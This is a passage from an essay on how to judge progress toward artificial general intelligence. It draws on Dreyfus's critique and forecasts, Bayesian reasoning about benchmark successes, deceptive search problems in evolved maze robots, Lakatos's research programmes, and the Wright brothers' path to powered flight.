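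John McCarthy (1986) replied more mildly in *Reply to Dreyfus's*. He agreed that the problem of giving computers common-sense knowledge was still unsolved, but said that this did not prove it unsolvable and that science takes a long time. He had proposed a research programme on common sense in 1958 and had expected it to be difficult. One of its tools, a formal kind of reasoning that can withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive, only appeared in the late 1970s.

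McCarthy's reply that science takes a long time is a fair answer to anyone who thinks 30 years of failure prove a task impossible. It is a much weaker defence of his approach, because an alchemist could have said the same. McCarthy was right not to give up on the problem, but most of the progress since then has come from language models, not from the logical methods he favoured.

The philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed Dreyfus's 1972 book in The New York Review of Books. He agreed that much depended on whether complex problems are made of the same elements as simple ones, only more of them. But he thought that Dreyfus, in arguing that they are not, had mixed together two kinds of human capacity. The first kind, such as telling the essential from the inessential, is part of what solving a problem means, so saying that machines lack it only repeats the claim that they can't solve the problem.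 Machines may well be unable to have the second kind, such as the experience of a situation suddenly organising itself around a promising idea, but Dreyfus hadn't shown that a machine needs that experience to find the solution.

In a letter responding to the review, Dreyfus conceded that a list of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible, but he argued that optimists had to show how a computer could either work without the human context of a problem or be programmed with it. This put the burden of proof on the optimists, whereas Feigenbaum and Feldman had put it on the sceptics. Neither side could prove its case, so they were partly arguing about which view to accept without proof.

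### How Dreyfus's own forecasts turned out

In 1965 Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each. He wrote that significant progress in the two harder areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

| Area | Some of his examples | His forecast for digital computers | What happened |
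|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Suitable | Programs already did this in 1965 |
| Simple-formal: explicit rules and manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Suitable | All became routine |
| Complex-formal: explicit rules but far too many possibilities | Chess, Go | Suitable only to a small extent | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
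| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Translating ordinary language, riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Intractable | Neural networks on digital computers translate well and read handwriting, but open-ended work in everyday settings remains difficult |

The forecasts for the two easier areas came true, but they were safe predictions. Both of the riskier forecasts were wrong.

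Chess is the clearest case, although Dreyfus qualified his claims about it. He insisted that his best-known sentence on the subject, that no chess program could play even amateur chess, was a description of the situation in 1965, not a prediction. He allowed that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better heuristics might go. He also suggested that a person who picked out the interesting part of the board and left the calculation to a machine would be a formidable opponent. But he thought that doubting the limit was near bordered on self-delusion. He expected there would always be games that people could win and machines couldn't, because a program that discards possibilities to save time will sometimes discard the winning one. People make that mistake too, so Deep Blue could beat Kasparov by making it less often than he did.

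According to American Heritage, most people saw Deep Blue's victory as a simple demonstration that a mass of calculation could master chess. The machine won by what Dreyfus called "counting out," a method he had expected to be less successful in chess. But he was right that taking it further would not lead to general intelligence, and Deep Blue's success did not carry over to the rest of intelligence.

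Dreyfus's views on language and perception are harder to judge. He thought people learn these skills from well-chosen examples, not from explicit rules, so programmers who tried to write the rules down would fail, and they largely did. He also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested that such tasks might need a computer whose individual parts do nothing simple or easy to describe and which naturally works with patterns and vague similarities. This describes a deep neural network quite well. Dreyfus assumed that it ruled out digital computers, but a digital computer can simulate such a network. In 1972 he declined to discuss the line of research that included Rosenblatt's perceptrons because, he wrote, it had produced no interesting results. He was right to criticise hand-written rules, but the approach he dismissed would eventually do many of the things he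 considered intractable.

Stager and Martinez warn that people who treat the present failures of language models as permanent limits are repeating his mistake. Their warning is a good reason to doubt claims of impossibility, but it doesn't show that the remaining obstacles will also be overcome. Arguing that they must be, because so many others have been, is first-step reasoning again, applied to the whole history of AI.

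### How much a success is worth

A success can fall short of proof and still be evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how much it is worth. Suppose an approach is either on the path, meaning that it will reach AGI or help whatever approach does, or a dead end. Then the probability that it is on the path, given a success, is

P(path | success) = P(success | path) × P(path) / [P(success | path) × P(path) + P(success | dead end) × P(dead end)]

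The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 approaches are on the right path and 70 are dead ends, so the probability that an approach is on the path before any results (the prior) is 30%. Suppose also that an approach on the path has a 90% chance of achieving some impressive result, so 27 of the 30 achieve it. If a dead end has a 60% chance of achieving the same result, 42 of the 70 dead ends do so, and 27 of the 69 successful approaches, or about 39%, are on the path. If a dead end has only a 10% chance, 7 dead ends succeed, and 27 of the 34 successful approaches, or about 79%, are on the path.

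| Chance that a dead end achieves the result | Probability of being on the path, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 39% |
| 10% | 30% | 79% |

The weak claim holds in every row, because the probability never reaches 100%. Dreyfus's strong claim holds only in the top row, where a dead end would have succeeded just as often, so the success is no evidence that the approach is on the right path. Climbing a tree belongs in that row, because monkeys climb trees whether or not anything will ever fly to the Moon. To defend the strong claim about AI in general, Dreyfus would have had to show that all of AI's successes were just as likely on a dead end.

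The chance that a dead-end approach would still succeed is the hardest number to estimate in practice, and people often set it too low. Newell, Shaw and Simon supposed that good chess required the core of human thinking. If that had been true, a dead end could hardly have produced a champion, and Deep Blue's victory would have been strong evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Once people knew how Deep Blue worked, they should have raised their estimate of what a dead end could do, and the victory lost most of its value as evidence. A score is therefore much more informative when we also know something about how the system achieved it.

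Mitchell describes a similar problem with the benchmarks of 2021. Systems had beaten human scores on tests of reading and language understanding, but many of these tests contained accidental statistical patterns that gave away the answers. A system could learn such a shortcut without acquiring the skill the test was named for, so even an approach that won't lead to general intelligence has a good chance of scoring well on a test with these patterns.

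A long list of successes may be no better evidence than a single success. Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of being on the right path, and would have a 90% chance of passing each of five tests if it is and a 60% chance if it is a dead end. If the test results are independent in each case, passing all five raises the probability that the approach is on the right path from 30% to about 76%. But if a single shortcut is enough to pass all five, the last four passes add nothing and the probability rises only to 39%. Success at tasks that have little in common is therefore stronger evidence than a series of records on similar tasks.

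The same rule applies to failures, and it supports Papert's complaint about small experiments. Suppose that with the computers of the 1960s, even an approach on the right path would fail at a hard task 90% of the time, and a dead end 95% of the time. A failure would lower the probability that an approach is on the right path only from 30% to about 29%. Nearly any approach would have failed on such small machines, so the failures of that decade were weak evidence, though Dreyfus treated them as a crucial experiment.

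How strongly a language model's success counts as evidence depends on which limitation someone thinks makes these models a dead end. A high score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the claim that they can only recombine what they have seen in training, unless developers had trained the model on very similar games. The same score is much weaker evidence against the claim that they cannot learn lastingly from experience, because a model with that limitation could still win if its harness preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, as GPT-6 Astra's did in its best run.

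## Can distance to a goal be measured when nobody knows the route?

Even strong evidence that an approach is on the right path doesn't show how long the path is. For some goals, a theory can show the distance well before anyone reaches them. Rocketry had such a theory in 1903, more than half a century before the first satellite reached orbit.

### When theory gives the distance

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards. It has to carry its own fuel, so early in the flight most of the thrust goes into accelerating fuel that the engine will burn later. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the cost of this:

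fuelled mass / empty mass = e^(speed needed / exhaust speed)

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and the empty mass includes the tanks and engines as well as the cargo. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, counting the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves the engine at 3.3 km/s, the exponent is 9.4 / 3.3, or about 2.85, and the ratio is about 17. Every tonne that reaches orbit therefore needs about 16 tonnes of fuel and oxygen at launch.

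Doubling the required speed doubles the exponent, which squares the ratio. A mission that required 18.8 km/s would need a ratio of about 300. Doubling the exhaust speed halves the exponent, which would cut the ratio for reaching orbit from 17 to about 4.

Suppose a team has built a rocket with this exhaust speed and a ratio of 4. It can reach about 4.6 km/s, roughly half of what orbit requires. Reaching orbit at the same exhaust speed would take a ratio four times as large, so half the speed doesn't mean the team is halfway there. But the team knows it could close the gap with lighter tanks, a faster exhaust, or a second rocket on top that carries on after the first one drops away. It can also calculate how much each would contribute before building anything.

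Nobody has a comparable equation for AGI. Researchers don't agree on which quantity matters most, and they don't know how much of it AGI would require. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's prediction error from its size, data and computation, but nobody knows how low that error would have to be for a model to count as AGI, or whether any level would be enough.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines this distance as "acquisition depth", the least work needed to obtain a system with a required capability. One of its examples is a chess endgame table, which stores the results of positions with few pieces left. Consulting the table takes very little computation, but building it takes a lot, and playing games is not the most efficient way to build one. A program could win more and more games without getting much closer to having a table.

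Acquisition depth also depends on what people have already made, which is why stepping stones shorten the distance to a goal. A programmer who can call a ready-made routine for solving equations doesn't have to write one, so a task that once took a lot of work now takes little. But to calculate the acquisition depth of AGI, someone would need to know the easiest way to build it, which nobody in the field knows.

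Sunehag, who works at Google DeepMind, also distinguishes the amount of work from the time it takes. Each improvement can take more work than the last while progress still speeds up, because more people and machines join in and share their results. Faster releases of new models are therefore poor evidence that little work remains.

### When getting closer leads away

Without a theory, people usually judge a system's distance from AGI by resemblance. The more it does of what AGI would do, the closer it seems. Computer scientists who study search methods have found problems, which they call deceptive, where this kind of measure leads away from the solution. A Chinese finger trap is a simple example. The goal is to get your fingers apart, but pulling them apart tightens the trap, so you have to push them together first.

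Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deception with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The researchers bred these networks instead of training them. A program started with 250 simple networks, let each steer for a fixed time, and favoured the highest scorers as parents of new networks with random changes. It repeated this for up to 250,000 trials in all.

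They compared two ways of scoring. Fitness-based search rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal. Novelty search ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for finishing somewhere new. For a robot that finished at point *x*, the novelty score was the average distance to the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)] / *k*

The other robots came from the current population and from an archive of earlier ones that had finished in unusual places. As a check, the researchers also ran the program with random scores.

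| Scoring | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tried |

In the hard maze, some dead ends stopped close to the goal, while the real route first led well away from it. A robot stuck in one of these dead ends scored higher than one that had made a good start on the real route, so the program kept breeding from the stuck robots. Scoring robots by their closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random.

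The networks and the breeding program were the same in each case, so the failure came from the measure. But Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze to be deceptive, so their result shows that closeness can be useless as a guide but doesn't show how often it is. The effect was smaller in a task they hadn't designed to be deceptive, breeding controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible. Rewarding distance tends to favour robots that fall forwards as far as they can, which is poor preparation for walking. Robots bred by novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those bred for distance.

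Novelty search also did well partly because the maze was enclosed. A robot could finish in only a limited number of places, and one of them was the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep finding new places forever by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search did hardly better than fitness-based search. They warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better. AI research is more like the open maze, since people can invent new kinds of program indefinitely without getting any nearer to general intelligence.

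They also mention the more modest precaution of tracking several measures at once. A search that is stuck on one measure may still make progress on another, although this does not rule out deception. For AGI, this is another reason to look separately at the ten ability scores of Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Stepping stones that look like something else

In *Questioning Objectives*, the opening chapter of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) extend the argument to human achievement. They claim that the stepping stones to great discoveries often seem unrelated to the discoveries they lead to.

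The idea came from Picbreeder, a website on which visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture, visitors chose the ones they liked, and the site produced altered copies for them to choose from again. Anyone could continue from a picture someone else had published. In *What if our objective-driven culture is stifling our creativity?*, Stanley told Jim O'Shaughnessy that he was breeding from an alien's face when its eyes slid down and began to look like wheels, and he turned the picture into a car. He would never have started from a face if he had wanted a car. His group went through the site's records and found that nearly every striking picture had a similar history.

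If few visitors tried to breed a particular picture, the records can't show how often such attempts fail. The researchers therefore tried it themselves, according to the University of Central Florida (2015). They chose a picture from the site as a target, and in each generation a program bred from the pictures that looked most like it. Stanley reported in workshop slides that the results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. He thought a better measure of similarity would make the results worse, because the ancestors of the site's best-known picture, a skull, did not look like skulls.

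The history of technology offers examples on both sides. Stanley points out that the people who developed vacuum tubes were not thinking about computers, although early electronic computers depended on them. He suspects that a team told to build a computer in 1850 would have produced neither vacuum tubes nor a computer. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never finished building it. The chips that train today's language models likewise descend from graphics processors for video games. But Tsiolkovsky and Goddard were thinking about space travel, and Goddard's first rocket resembled later ones.

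Stanley and Lehman accept objectives in some cases. Stanley told the website Farnam Street that "You can set modest objectives", and he made a similar exception for very simple problems when he spoke to O'Shaughnessy. The reason, according to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, is that the more ambitious the goal, the less a rising score reveals about how to reach it. In his notes on the book, Andy Matuschak takes it to mean that objectives often mislead when the goal is more than one stepping stone away.

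This exception makes the advice hard to apply to AGI. If Amodei is right that models will soon do Nobel-level research, AGI may be one stepping stone away, and researchers should aim straight for it. If LeCun is right, it is several stepping stones away, and they should explore more widely. Both could accept everything in the book and still disagree about what to do, because the advice depends on the distance to AGI, which they disagree about.

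The book's argument weakens the common objection that language models only predict the next word, which looks nothing like thinking, because stepping stones often look nothing like the goal. It equally weakens the claim that these models must be close to AGI because they talk like people.

### The same output from different networks

Resemblance can also mislead in a way that no test of a system's output would reveal. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Stanley, Lehman and colleagues (2025) returned to the Picbreeder skull to ask whether a network that performs well must also have a good internal representation, meaning the way its units and connections encode what it has learned.

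The skull suits this question because its network is easy to inspect. The network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point draws the picture. The researchers can draw the activity of each unit in the same way and watch the skull take shape step by step. They also used stochastic gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that developers use to train language models, to train another network to produce the same skull.

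The two networks produced the same picture in very different ways. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that in the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight opened and closed the skull's mouth. The trained network assembled the skull from what he called meaningless blobs. Kumar and colleagues call its representation *fractured* because it splits what should be one idea into disconnected pieces. For example, changing one side of a symmetrical face might leave the other side unchanged. They also call it *entangled* because things that should be independent affect one another, so changing the size of an eye might alter the background.

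If large language models have the same defect, it could limit what further training achieves. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that does arithmetic with one set of units in calculus and another in physics. A better method of arithmetic learned in calculus would not carry over to physics, and this problem would grow if the model had to keep learning throughout its use. Two models with identical scores today could then need very different amounts of further work. The maze experiments had shown a hint of this. Both methods always solved the medium maze, but the goal-driven networks had about 67 connections on average and those from novelty search had about 25.

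The evidence that this happens in language models is thin. Kumar and colleagues offer the skull as an analogy and say that their pictures come from a toy domain. When Stanley discussed with O'Shaughnessy whether large models are fractured in this way, he said, "We don't know." There is also reason to expect language models to differ. A network trained on one fixed picture does no better by treating the mouth as a part that can move, whereas the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull had drawn many different pictures. A language model has to predict text about arithmetic in thousands of settings with a limited number of parameters, which should somewhat favor reusing one method. Researchers who study the insides of these models would have to determine whether this happens often enough.

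*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) develops the hypothesis. It distinguishes networks that agree only on the data they usually receive from networks that would also agree if someone intervened and changed part of the process behind the data. This suggests looking for fracture by changing one thing at a time and checking whether everything that depends on it changes too, which an ordinary benchmark score does not check.

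### Predictions and patches

Another way to judge an approach is by how its supporters and critics deal with surprises. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos suggested judging whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share the same core ideas. When a result doesn't fit, supporters normally keep the core and change some other assumption. Lakatos called a programme progressive if such changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away past failures.

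*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when it is fair to change the standards for AI, illustrates the difference with astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth had also added to their theory, by putting extra circles in the planets' paths, but these fitted the known movements without predicting anything new.

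In the debate about language models, each side can make predictions or patches of its own.

| Position | New prediction | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | Naming an ability that the next, larger model will gain without special training for it | Training a model on tasks like the ones it failed and calling the weakness solved |
| Something important is missing | Naming the missing part and what models will be unable to do until someone adds it | Naming a different missing part each time models succeed without the last one |
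| Language models are a dead end | Naming a task that they won't manage by a certain date, or that a rival approach will manage first | Deciding that a task never needed intelligence once a model has done it |

Amodei's forecast that models would do all the work of software developers within a year is the right kind of prediction because it is surprising and has a deadline, January 2027. If the forecast fails, simply moving the date would be a patch, and so would lowering the definition of AGI to fit what models can do by then.

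Additions to the harness are harder to classify. Developers often let a model keep a file of notes because it can't learn permanently from use. That doesn't necessarily make the notes a patch, since Neptune was also an addition that rescued a theory from an awkward fact. An addition is more than a patch if it has consequences beyond the problem it was meant to fix. If notes can replace continual learning, a model that keeps them should get steadily better at a job over several months, as a new employee does, including at tasks its developers hadn't thought of. The notes are a patch if the model merely stops repeating the mistakes it wrote down.

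The same standard applies to critics of language models. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems on which it claims language models have made no progress: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Such a list becomes a prediction only when somebody specifies in advance how to test it. No model is perfectly reliable, so without an agreed error rate, a critic could always say that reliability remains unsolved.

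*Summits and Goalposts* counts Chollet's series of ARC-AGI tests as progressive because each version gives the next ability to look for and a way to measure it. This is a fair defence of the tests. But low scores at a test's launch are weak support for any theory about the limits of language models, since designers can try out existing models and keep the tasks those models fail. The scores of later models are a better test of such theories. When the essay appeared, the leading models it listed scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was scoring far higher with either harness, so anyone who had taken the low scores as a sign of a lasting limit had made a testable prediction that turned out to be wrong.

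A research programme can also be progressive without moving toward AGI, as computer chess was up to Deep Blue. Predictions about language models are therefore a better test of progress toward AGI when they concern abilities that developers haven't specifically trained.

A research programme's current state also doesn't determine its future. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) proposes a neutral category for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating, and neural networks may well have fit it in the 1970s. Anyone who applied Lakatos's criterion in 1975 would probably have backed expert systems instead.

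## Could anyone have told around 1900 that powered flight was near?

We can compare judgements from around 1900 about how near powered flight was with what happened, which we cannot yet do for AGI. On 17 December 1903 the brothers Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in a heavier-than-air machine. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet (260 metres). By 1905 they could fly 24 miles at a time.

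Earlier flights gave little hint that powered flight was near. In *The Invention of the Airplane*, Bradshaw and Lienert counted 39 craft that other inventors tested up to 1906, and only four of them flew further than 300 feet. In *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*, Bradshaw fitted a line to the best distances that other inventors achieved between 1799 and the end of 1905, and it slopes slightly downwards. Anyone who judged by distance flown would have seen no progress in a century of work. People who looked at the separate parts of the problem could see much more progress.

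### Stepping stones and dead ends before the Wrights

Balloons had carried people since 1783, so for most of the nineteenth century they were the obvious way to fly. *Boltzmann and the art of flying* (Dahmen, 2007) describes an 1894 lecture in Vienna in which the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained that a balloon needs about a thousand times the volume of the person it lifts, and that such a bulky object can't move fast. Inventors put engines on balloons and steered them, but doubling an airship's speed takes about eight times the power. Balloons could fly, but developing them did not lead to the aeroplane. An article in *The Fortnightly Review* reports one authority's opinion that they had even hindered the study of flight by drawing attention away from wings.

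Other inventors copied birds and built machines with flapping wings. Boltzmann preferred propellers, arguing that raising the wings wastes much of the work done in pushing them down, and that moving wings make a machine weaker and its behavior harder to calculate. Flapping wings did not become a practical way to carry people, but the study of birds led to the curved wing, which later machines needed.

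In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley proposed a flying machine with a fixed wing to hold it up and a separate device to push it forwards. Five years later he launched a small glider by hand from the top of a hill, using gravity for the push. His idea was a stepping stone because it divided the problem of flight into several that people could work on separately.

The German engineer Otto Lilienthal spent about twenty years measuring the forces on curved wings before he built and flew gliders. He made some 2,000 glides, a few of them longer than 1,000 feet, and died after a crash in 1896. He balanced by swinging his body, which worked only for small gliders and often wasn't quick enough. His measurements and his example of practising in the air helped lead to powered flight, but his method of control did not.

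Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, worked on the engine first. In 1894 he tested a four-ton steam-powered machine that cost him £20,000 and had a wingspan of more than 100 feet. It ran down an 1,800-foot track, rose about two feet, broke a guard rail and never ran again. According to Bradshaw and Lienert, the historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called inventors like Maxim "chauffeurs" because they expected to drive a machine into the air like a car. The test showed that an engine could lift its own weight and several tons more. But nobody could have balanced the machine once it left the track, even with a bigger engine.

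Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, came closer. In 1896 his unmanned steam-powered models, with wings about 14 feet across, flew a kilometre or more over the Potomac River. He then built a version more than three times as wide to carry his assistant, Charles Manly. According to Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take*, a catapult launched the machine on 7 October and again on 8 December 1903, and both times it fell straight into the river.

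The models had been strong evidence that powered flight was possible but weak evidence that the large machine would work. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who built gliders, had argued in *Chanute Experiments* that useful tests needed a full-sized machine with a person on board, because models "cannot relate the vicissitudes which they have encountered". Langley's models had flown without a pilot. He blamed the launching gear for the large machine's failure, but its structure was also weak, and even after a clean launch, Manly would have had to learn to fly during his first flight.

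### Wilbur Wright's division of the problem

Wilbur Wright lectured to the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago on 18 September 1901, at the invitation of its president, Chanute. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), he divided the difficulties of flight into three kinds: building wings, generating and applying power, and balancing and steering. He thought the first two were solved "to a certain extent", because wings could carry an engine and a pilot, and engines could drive them fast enough. As evidence he cited an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, that had lifted itself but could not be steered. He said "the age of flying machines will have arrived" once somebody had solved balance and steering.

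He also explained why flight had lagged behind other kinds of travel. A boat that does 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still do 4 miles an hour with one horsepower, so its builders can start small and improve. An aeroplane that does 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower can't fly at all with less than about 500. This threshold helps to explain the flat line in Bradshaw's graph, because a powered machine could have most of what it needed to fly and still cover no distance. Gliders avoided the problem because gravity powered them, so inventors could learn about wings and balance before they had a suitable engine.

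Wilbur believed the main obstacle to flight was lack of practice. He and Orville reckoned Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, in glides of around ten seconds. A cyclist with that little practice would not be ready to ride through a crowded city street. The brothers hoped to practise for hours by flying a glider on a rope in a steady wind, but in 1900 they managed only about two minutes of gliding.

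The Wrights had nevertheless found a better way to balance a glider. The pilot lay flat and twisted the wings, so that one wingtip met the air at a steeper angle and rose. He controlled the climb with a small movable surface in front. Because he didn't have to shift his weight to balance, they could build a much larger glider than anyone had thought safe.

The lecture also contains an estimate of the power needed. From the angle of their glides, Wilbur calculated that air resistance on the 1901 glider and its pilot was about 40 pounds at 24 miles an hour. Power is force times speed, and one horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second. Since 24 miles an hour is 35.2 feet per second, this comes to

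40 × 35.2 / 550 ≈ 2.6 horsepower

Wilbur gave a slightly lower figure, 2⅓. Carrying the engine's own weight would take more power, so he estimated that the machine would need a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds. Chanute said in his introduction to the lecture that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. At that rate a 6-horsepower engine would have weighed 360 pounds, one and a half times as much as the glider and pilot together. By 1901 a petrol engine could weigh 12½ to 15 pounds per horsepower, or 75 to 90 pounds for 6 horsepower, which was less than the 100 pounds Wilbur had allowed.

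### Finding the missing lift

The weak point in Wilbur's account was the wings. The brothers had calculated the lift of their 1901 glider with the accepted formula:

lift = *k* × *V*² × *S* × *C*

Here *V* is the wind speed in miles per hour and *S* is the wing area in square feet. The number *k*, called Smeaton's coefficient, gives the pressure of the wind on a flat surface facing it head-on, and engineers had long taken it to be 0.005. *C* is the fraction of that pressure on a curved wing at a given angle, and Lilienthal's table put it at 0.545 for 3°. With 308 square feet of wing in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, the formula gives 243 pounds, just enough to lift the glider and its pilot, which together weighed 240 pounds.

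In reality that wind wouldn't hold up even the empty glider, which weighed about 100 pounds. In the lecture Wilbur listed several likely errors and roughly how large he thought each one was. Applying them one after another accounts for most of the missing lift:

| Correction | Predicted lift |
|---|---|
| None | 243 lb |
| The wind gauge read nearly 15% too high | 183 lb |
| Smeaton's coefficient is at least 20% too high | 153 lb |
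| Lilienthal's figure is nearly 50% too high | 102 lb |

He also suspected that placing one wing above the other reduced the lift a little further.

On the journey home from Kitty Hawk, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission dates to 20–22 August 1901, Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. Bradshaw and Lienert also give a gloomier version, that it would not happen in the brothers' lifetimes. Wilbur told the story in a 1908 speech and added that he had avoided predictions ever since. Less than a month after the remark, he told the engineers in Chicago that only one serious difficulty remained. He had learned something in between, but not enough to explain such a large difference, so the remark on the way home probably reflected his discouragement more than his knowledge.

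Between September and November 1901 the Wright brothers built three instruments for measuring lift, two of them wind tunnels, in which a fan blew air over model wings a few inches long. With the last one they measured fifty shapes in three weeks. They found that long, narrow wings worked better than short, broad ones, and that the highest point of the curve should be near the front. They also settled on about 0.0033 for Smeaton's coefficient, so the accepted figure was about 50% too high.

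The 1902 glider had the new wings. It also had a movable tail rudder, because twisting the wings of the 1901 glider had sometimes swung it in the wrong direction. Bradshaw and Lienert call it the first successful aircraft with control in all three directions: tipping the nose up or down, swinging it left or right, and rolling from side to side. It flew no further than Lilienthal had, so its distance still didn't show how much the brothers had achieved.

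### Power for the 1903 machine

The brothers now needed an engine and propellers. The machine they flew in 1903 had to overcome about 90 pounds of drag at about 44 feet per second, or 30 miles an hour. The power needed was therefore

90 × 44 / 550 = 7.2 horsepower

Their engine gave about 12 horsepower, so the propellers had to turn at least 60% of its power into useful work. Existing theory didn't help them design propellers that good. The brothers reasoned that a propeller is a wing moving in a circle, with its lift pointing forwards, and went back to their wind tunnel to find the best shape. They later put the efficiency of their first propellers at 66%, which gives 7.9 useful horsepower, about 10% more than they needed.

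Langley's engine weighed about as much as the Wrights' and produced more than four times the power, but his aircraft still failed to fly. More power would have given the Wrights a more comfortable margin.

### Testing parts instead of whole machines

Bradshaw and Lienert think the Wright brothers' method explains their success better than their skill with materials, their teamwork or even their interest in control. Most inventors designed a complete craft, took it outside and measured how far it flew. For example, in 1896 Chanute built a glider with six pairs of wings that he could rearrange. After many changes it flew 82 feet, and after he added another surface on top it flew 188. But distance alone doesn't show whether a longer flight came from better wings, a steadier wind or a luckier pilot.

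There were also far too many designs to try. Bradshaw and Lienert list nine features that early inventors varied, such as the number, shape and position of the wings, and the inventors' choices for these alone allow 12,960,000 combinations. But a flying machine only has to produce enough lift and thrust and let its pilot control it. The Wrights set a target for each of these functions and looked for a part that met it. When a wing did badly in the wind tunnel, they could rule out every design that used it, which Bradshaw estimates at tens or hundreds of thousands.

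This explanation is persuasive but probably too simple. Cayley had published the division into functions a century earlier, so anyone could have used it, and Lilienthal had measured wings separately for two decades. Bradshaw and Lienert also say that the brothers had largely solved control with a kite in 1899, which leaves out the trouble that led to the movable rudder. *Flying bicycles* (2005) instead emphasises how the brothers reasoned, including how they used their knowledge of wings to understand propellers. We can't tell from one success which of these habits mattered most.

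Bradshaw's most useful observation for judging progress is that the Wrights were discouraged by their 1901 glider, even though it flew nearly as well as any craft before it. Another inventor might have celebrated, but the glider produced much less lift than the Wrights had calculated. Because they compared it with their prediction rather than with earlier craft, they learned that something they believed about wings was wrong.

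### What the forecasters expected

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his time, was the leading pessimist. In his September 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he wrote that the answer depended first on scientific discoveries that nobody had yet made. He expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect" (reprinted in Futility Closet, *Down to Earth*, 2009).

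He made his main technical argument in *The Independent* in October 1903, and *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper article, summarizes it. If an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long therefore weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry double the load.

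The geometry is correct, but good builders don't have to enlarge every part in proportion. The Wrights' 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing and weighed about 52 pounds. Their 1901 glider had 308 square feet and weighed 98 pounds. Newcomb's rule would have predicted about 133 pounds, but the weight grew almost exactly in proportion to the wing area. Wilbur's lecture had been in print for nearly two years when Newcomb's article appeared. Newcomb's argument was much stronger against Langley, who was trying to enlarge a successful model.

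In the same article Newcomb asked how an aeroplane could ever stop, since without speed its pilot would fall "a dead mass". He imagined the machine moving at several hundred feet per second, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024). Wilbur had predicted in 1901 that the first flying machines might not do much more than 20 miles an hour, or about 30 feet per second. He had also reported landing the 1900 glider at more than 20 miles an hour while lying flat, without hurting himself or damaging the machine.

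Physicists had another reason for doubt, in a formula that went back to Isaac Newton. It implied that the force of the air on a flat plate is proportional to the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At 3°, the plate would get about 0.3% of the force it gets when it faces the wind squarely. Lilienthal's measurements, published in 1889, gave 54.5% for a curved wing at that angle, or about 36% after Wilbur's correction. The formula was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred at the small angles that matter for flight. Boltzmann knew of Lilienthal's work and told a lecture audience in 1894 that aeroplanes were the best hope for air travel. He then flew a small model across the hall.

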